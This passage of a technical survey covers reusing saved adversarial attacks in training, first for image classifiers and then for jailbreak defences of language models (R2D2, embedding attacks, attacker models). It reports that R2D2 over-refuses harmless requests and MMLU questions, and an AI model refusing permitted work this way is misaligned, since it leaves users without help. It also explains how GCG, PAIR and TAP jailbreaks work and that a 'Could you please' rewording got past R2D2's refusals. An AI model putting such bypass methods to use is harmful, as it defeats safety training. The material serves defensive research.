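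The strongest evidence comes from ten repeated runs on CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-10, a much larger network than the ResNet-18 on which Jia and colleagues found FGSM-MEP stable. Random-start FGSM collapsed in all ten runs, FGSM-MEP in six and FGSM-PCO in none. With only ten runs, FGSM-PCO's failure rate could be as high as about one in four, but the difference from FGSM-MEP is large. Starting from a saved perturbation and penalizing changed predictions, as FGSM-MEP does, therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse on large networks. FGSM-PCO took 421 minutes to train and kept 29.80% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 1,397 minutes and 32.36% for training on fresh PGD attacks.

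FGSM-PCO did not improve robustness to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. It scored 48.04%, compared with 48.23% for FGSM-MEP and 48.77% for fresh PGD training. Under PGD-10, it led FGSM-MEP by 1.2 points and fresh PGD training by 3.1.

*FastAT Benchmark* reports less favourable results on harder datasets. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. FGSM-PGI is the benchmark's name for Jia and colleagues' method.

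| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69% / 48.52% | 64.45% / 19.97% | 59.67% / 11.24% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% / 49.89% | 56.61% / 26.29% | 47.89% / 19.55% |
| Fresh PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% |

FGSM-PCO had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness of the three on every dataset, which is the usual pattern for a model trained on weak attacks. It doesn't seem to have collapsed, since its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation between seeds of less than half a point on every dataset, but it was 8 points less robust than FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet.

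The benchmark's settings may put FGSM-PCO at a disadvantage. All models in the benchmark use label smoothing of 0.4, which trains them to give the correct class a probability of only about 0.64 on CIFAR-10. λ then rarely goes much above that, so the step, which should shrink when an attack fails, rarely falls below about 0.7ε. This would weaken the protection against collapse, but it doesn't obviously explain the low robustness of runs that did not collapse.

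## Does reuse carry over to language models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and users get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. Generating attacks is the bottleneck in adversarial training against jailbreaks, as it is for images, but the problem is much worse because a text attack takes thousands of times as much computation. To reduce this computation, R2D2, a defence from 2024, saved a pool of attack prompts and refined them throughout training. Most later methods reduced the computation each attack takes, so there is less to gain from reusing attacks.

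### Why text attacks take so much computation

An image attack can move every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can be replaced but not slightly changed. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used text attack, adds a string of tokens to a request. At each step it uses the gradient to propose token swaps in that string, runs the model on 512 candidates and keeps the best one. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 513 forward passes and one backward pass per GCG step. A PGD step takes one of each.

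GCG also needs more steps. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses 500 steps in its tests, or about 257,000 passes per prompt, compared with 20 for PGD-10. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

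Fine-tuning also leaves fewer epochs in which to reuse a saved attack. The image classifiers in most of the tests above trained for 30 to 110 epochs, while Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for 2 to 20. In a two-epoch run, a program could reuse each saved attack only once.

Jailbreak prompts are in one way easier to reuse than image perturbations. An image perturbation has to stay within a budget around a clean image, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can be any text that produces the harmful output. A saved prompt therefore needs no projection, and random crops can't misalign it.

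### R2D2's pool of prompts

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) alongside HarmBench, their benchmark for attacks and defences, and cite the free training of Shafahi and colleagues as a model for it. The pool holds 180 entries, each with an attack prompt x and a target string t, the harmful reply that the attack tries to get. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 8 entries at random.
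2. Run five GCG steps on each prompt against the current model, starting from the saved version.
3. Put the improved prompts back in the pool.
4. Compute the loss on these prompts, add the loss on a batch of ordinary conversations, and update the weights.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool.

The loss on an attack prompt is

$$-\log\big(1 - f(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

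where f gives the probability of a reply. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply. It is 2.3 when the model gives that reply a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. The second term pushes the model towards a fixed refusal. The ordinary conversations keep it useful.

The small pool of prompts makes up for the short training run. A prompt comes up about once in 22 updates, compared with once in 391 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the model changes less between visits. In the 500 updates of the published run, a prompt that was never reset would get about 22 visits and 110 GCG steps. With resets, the original prompts last about 220 updates on average and get about 50 steps, a tenth of a full attack. Image methods such as ATTA discard all their saved perturbations at once, while R2D2 always keeps some older prompts. Mazeika and colleagues say they reset prompts for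 diversity.

The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating fresh prompts would have taken 160 GPU-minutes per update, or about 1,330 GPU-hours over the run.

### Robustness and loss of usefulness

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model in 5.9% of cases, and against Llama 2 7B Chat, the most comparable of the robust models in the benchmark, in 31.8%. R2D2 did much worse against attacks unlike GCG. On HarmBench's standard behaviours, PAIR, which has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request, succeeded in 58.5% of cases, and TAP, which searches a branching tree of such rewrites, succeeded in 68.3%. Training on fresh GCG prompts would probably have left the same weakness, since it comes from training on a single type of attack.

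Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 lost only a little usefulness. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a related chat model. Xhonneux and colleagues later found a larger loss when they tested it on 40 harmless requests written in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please", and the same rewording could also get it to answer a harmful request.

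Standard tests had missed this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base model. But people usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added it, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions.

The starting model and the narrow style of the training requests seem more likely than the saved pool to be the main causes of the refusals. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat, which still complied with 93.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, down from 97.6% before training. Xhonneux and colleagues used no saved prompts in training, but their models were also sensitive to wording,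 and one answered only 65% of the harmless requests. A direct test would train the same model on fresh GCG prompts, but Mazeika and colleagues did not run one, so the robustness or usefulness lost through reuse itself has not been measured.

### Attacks on embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers instead of the tokens, which makes PGD possible again:

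$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big)$$

Here x is the embedded prompt and ŷ is the harmful reply. The attack makes that particular reply more likely, whereas an image attack usually raises the loss on the correct answer. The budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to each token's embedding, and for the 7-billion-parameter models it was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's size.

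The table compares the computation needed to attack one prompt for one weight update.

| Attack | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|
| Fresh GCG, 500 steps | 257,000 |
| R2D2, five GCG steps on a saved prompt | 2,570 |
| Fresh embedding attack, 10 steps | 20 |
| Fresh embedding attack, 1 step | 2 |

Saving prompts reduces the computation for GCG training by a factor of 100, but a fresh embedding attack still takes only 1/128 as much computation. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2's full training run takes 299 times as much computation as CAPO, one of their two methods. They assume the settings in R2D2's code repository, which are 32 attack prompts per update and 2,000 updates. With the 8 prompts and 500 updates that the HarmBench paper reports, the ratio would be about 19.

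Users can't type embedding perturbations, so the method helps only if the robustness carries over to real text, which it mostly did. On 40 harmful requests, training Zephyr 7B this way cut the success rates of two attacks, GCG from 75% to 5% and PAIR from 87.5% to 10%. The model still answered 99% of the harmless test requests, and its MMLU score fell by 3.6 points. But PAIR still succeeded against Mistral 7B in 77.5% of cases.

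Reuse could still reduce the ten attack steps to one, but a fresh one-step attack already does that. CAPO with a one-step attack lowered GCG's success rate against Gemma, a small Google model, by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but its scores on the usefulness tests fell slightly more. With 40 test requests, the 10-point gap is only four requests, so the two versions are roughly equal. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only against GCG, so they can't rule out catastrophic overfitting, which would show up under a multi-step attack on the embeddings. If one-step training did collapse in longer runs, saved perturbations might help, as they did on images.

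R2D2 is now mainly a baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four of the model's hidden layers as well as the embeddings. Their model matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with some attacks in real text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT takes about as long to run as the methods of Xhonneux's group.

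### Attacker models and replayed prompts

Several methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning to train both an attacker, a language model that writes jailbreaks, and a defender against it. The attacker can write a new prompt in one go because its weights already contain the results of earlier searches. *CHASE* (2026) trained a defender only on prompts collected from such an attacker. The defender's average score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful its replies are, fell by 43.2% across five attacks it had not trained on.

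An attacker can go stale in the same way as a saved perturbation. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing a defender whose attacker keeps learning with one whose attacker is frozen after its initial training but still writes new tasks.

Some of these methods also save individual prompts, usually to replay them rather than refine them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one model as both attacker and defender. It stores cases in which the attacker failed to break through or the defender failed to refuse, and samples them with a rule that balances hard cases against rarely used ones. *DACE* (2026) keeps an archive of successful attacks, updates each attack's count of successes and failures at every replay, and drops some attacks. Each training batch mixes archived attacks with new ones to limit forgetting, which was also why Mahdi and colleagues replayed old images.

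The closest match to ATTA's warm start is in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). Its attacker learns to write suffixes that make a model follow instructions hidden in a document. After the first attempt on a training example, the attacker is given the best suffix so far for that example and tries to improve on it. The saved suffix helps train the attacker, but there is no sign that the defended model trains on it.

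### Persistent PGD in interpretability research

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a saved attack for a different purpose. They split the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple, interpretable parts. For any text, the model should need only a few of these parts, and switching off the others, fully or partly, should leave its output unchanged.

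A second network estimates how necessary each part is, from g = 0 (not needed) to g = 1 (essential). The strength at which the part then runs is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where r, the source, is a number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 0.2 and r = 0.5 runs at 60% strength. An essential part always runs at full strength, whatever r is. The adversary chooses the sources to change the model's output as much as possible, and the training program adjusts the parts and the estimates to keep the output the same. Random sources weren't enough. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on them could fail worse than random guessing when an adversary chose the sources.

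Searching for new sources on every batch would be slow, so the training program keeps one set and reuses it as the text changes. The optimiser, Adam, takes three steps on the sources per batch, and the last step shares its backward pass with the weight update, as in free training. The set has one source for each part at each of 512 text positions in each of the batch's 64 slots. For 38,912 parts, this makes about 1.3 billion sources, or 5 GB at 32 bits each. The total depends on the batch size and not on the amount of text, as in image methods that pass perturbations from one batch to the next.

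The mismatch between sources and text is useful here because Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find faults that affect many texts. A setting that breaks the model on one text may only be exploiting harmless noise. Adam usually moves a value by about its learning rate at each step, here 0.01, so a source changes by about 0.03 per batch. It needs more than 30 batches to get from 0 to 1, which is too slow to fit any single text.

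Bushnaq and colleagues call persistent PGD a heuristic and warn that training might trap the adversary at a local extremum. For example, a source might settle at 0 and training might then make that setting harmless. Setting the source to 1 might still break the output, but if moving it slightly above 0 reduces the error, the gradient keeps it at 0. The adversarial loss would then be low because the adversary is stuck, and the decomposition would look better than it is.

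They therefore evaluate with new sources on every batch and more optimiser steps. The new sources start away from any trap, and the extra steps make up for losing the head start that reuse gives. All the texts in an evaluation batch share the same sources, so the adversary can't adapt to a single text. The table shows the KL divergence between the output and the original model's output.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
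|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8 (in natural-log units), so the output after 160 steps was worse than a blind guess. Evaluating only at 20 steps would have missed this failure. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all to 160. They also argue that complete robustness would be too strict a goal, because a strong enough adversary can make many small, harmless errors add up.

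### What each method saves

| Method | What it saves | For how long | What a saved item belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA, for images | One perturbation per image | Up to 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 | One training image |
| R2D2 | 180 attack prompts | Until a random reset | One harmful target reply |
| Embedding attacks | Nothing | One weight update | One prompt |
| Replay of past jailbreaks | Whole prompts | Until the program drops them | One harmful request |
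| Best suffix so far | One suffix per example | Until the attacker finds a better one | One training example |
| Persistent PGD | 1.3 billion sources | The whole run of 400,000 updates | A slot in the batch, whatever text is in it |

Like ATTA, R2D2 and persistent PGD refine a saved attack with a few steps per update, but they don't tie it to a fixed clean input. The number of saved attacks also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so training reuses each attack often even if it uses most texts only once or twice.
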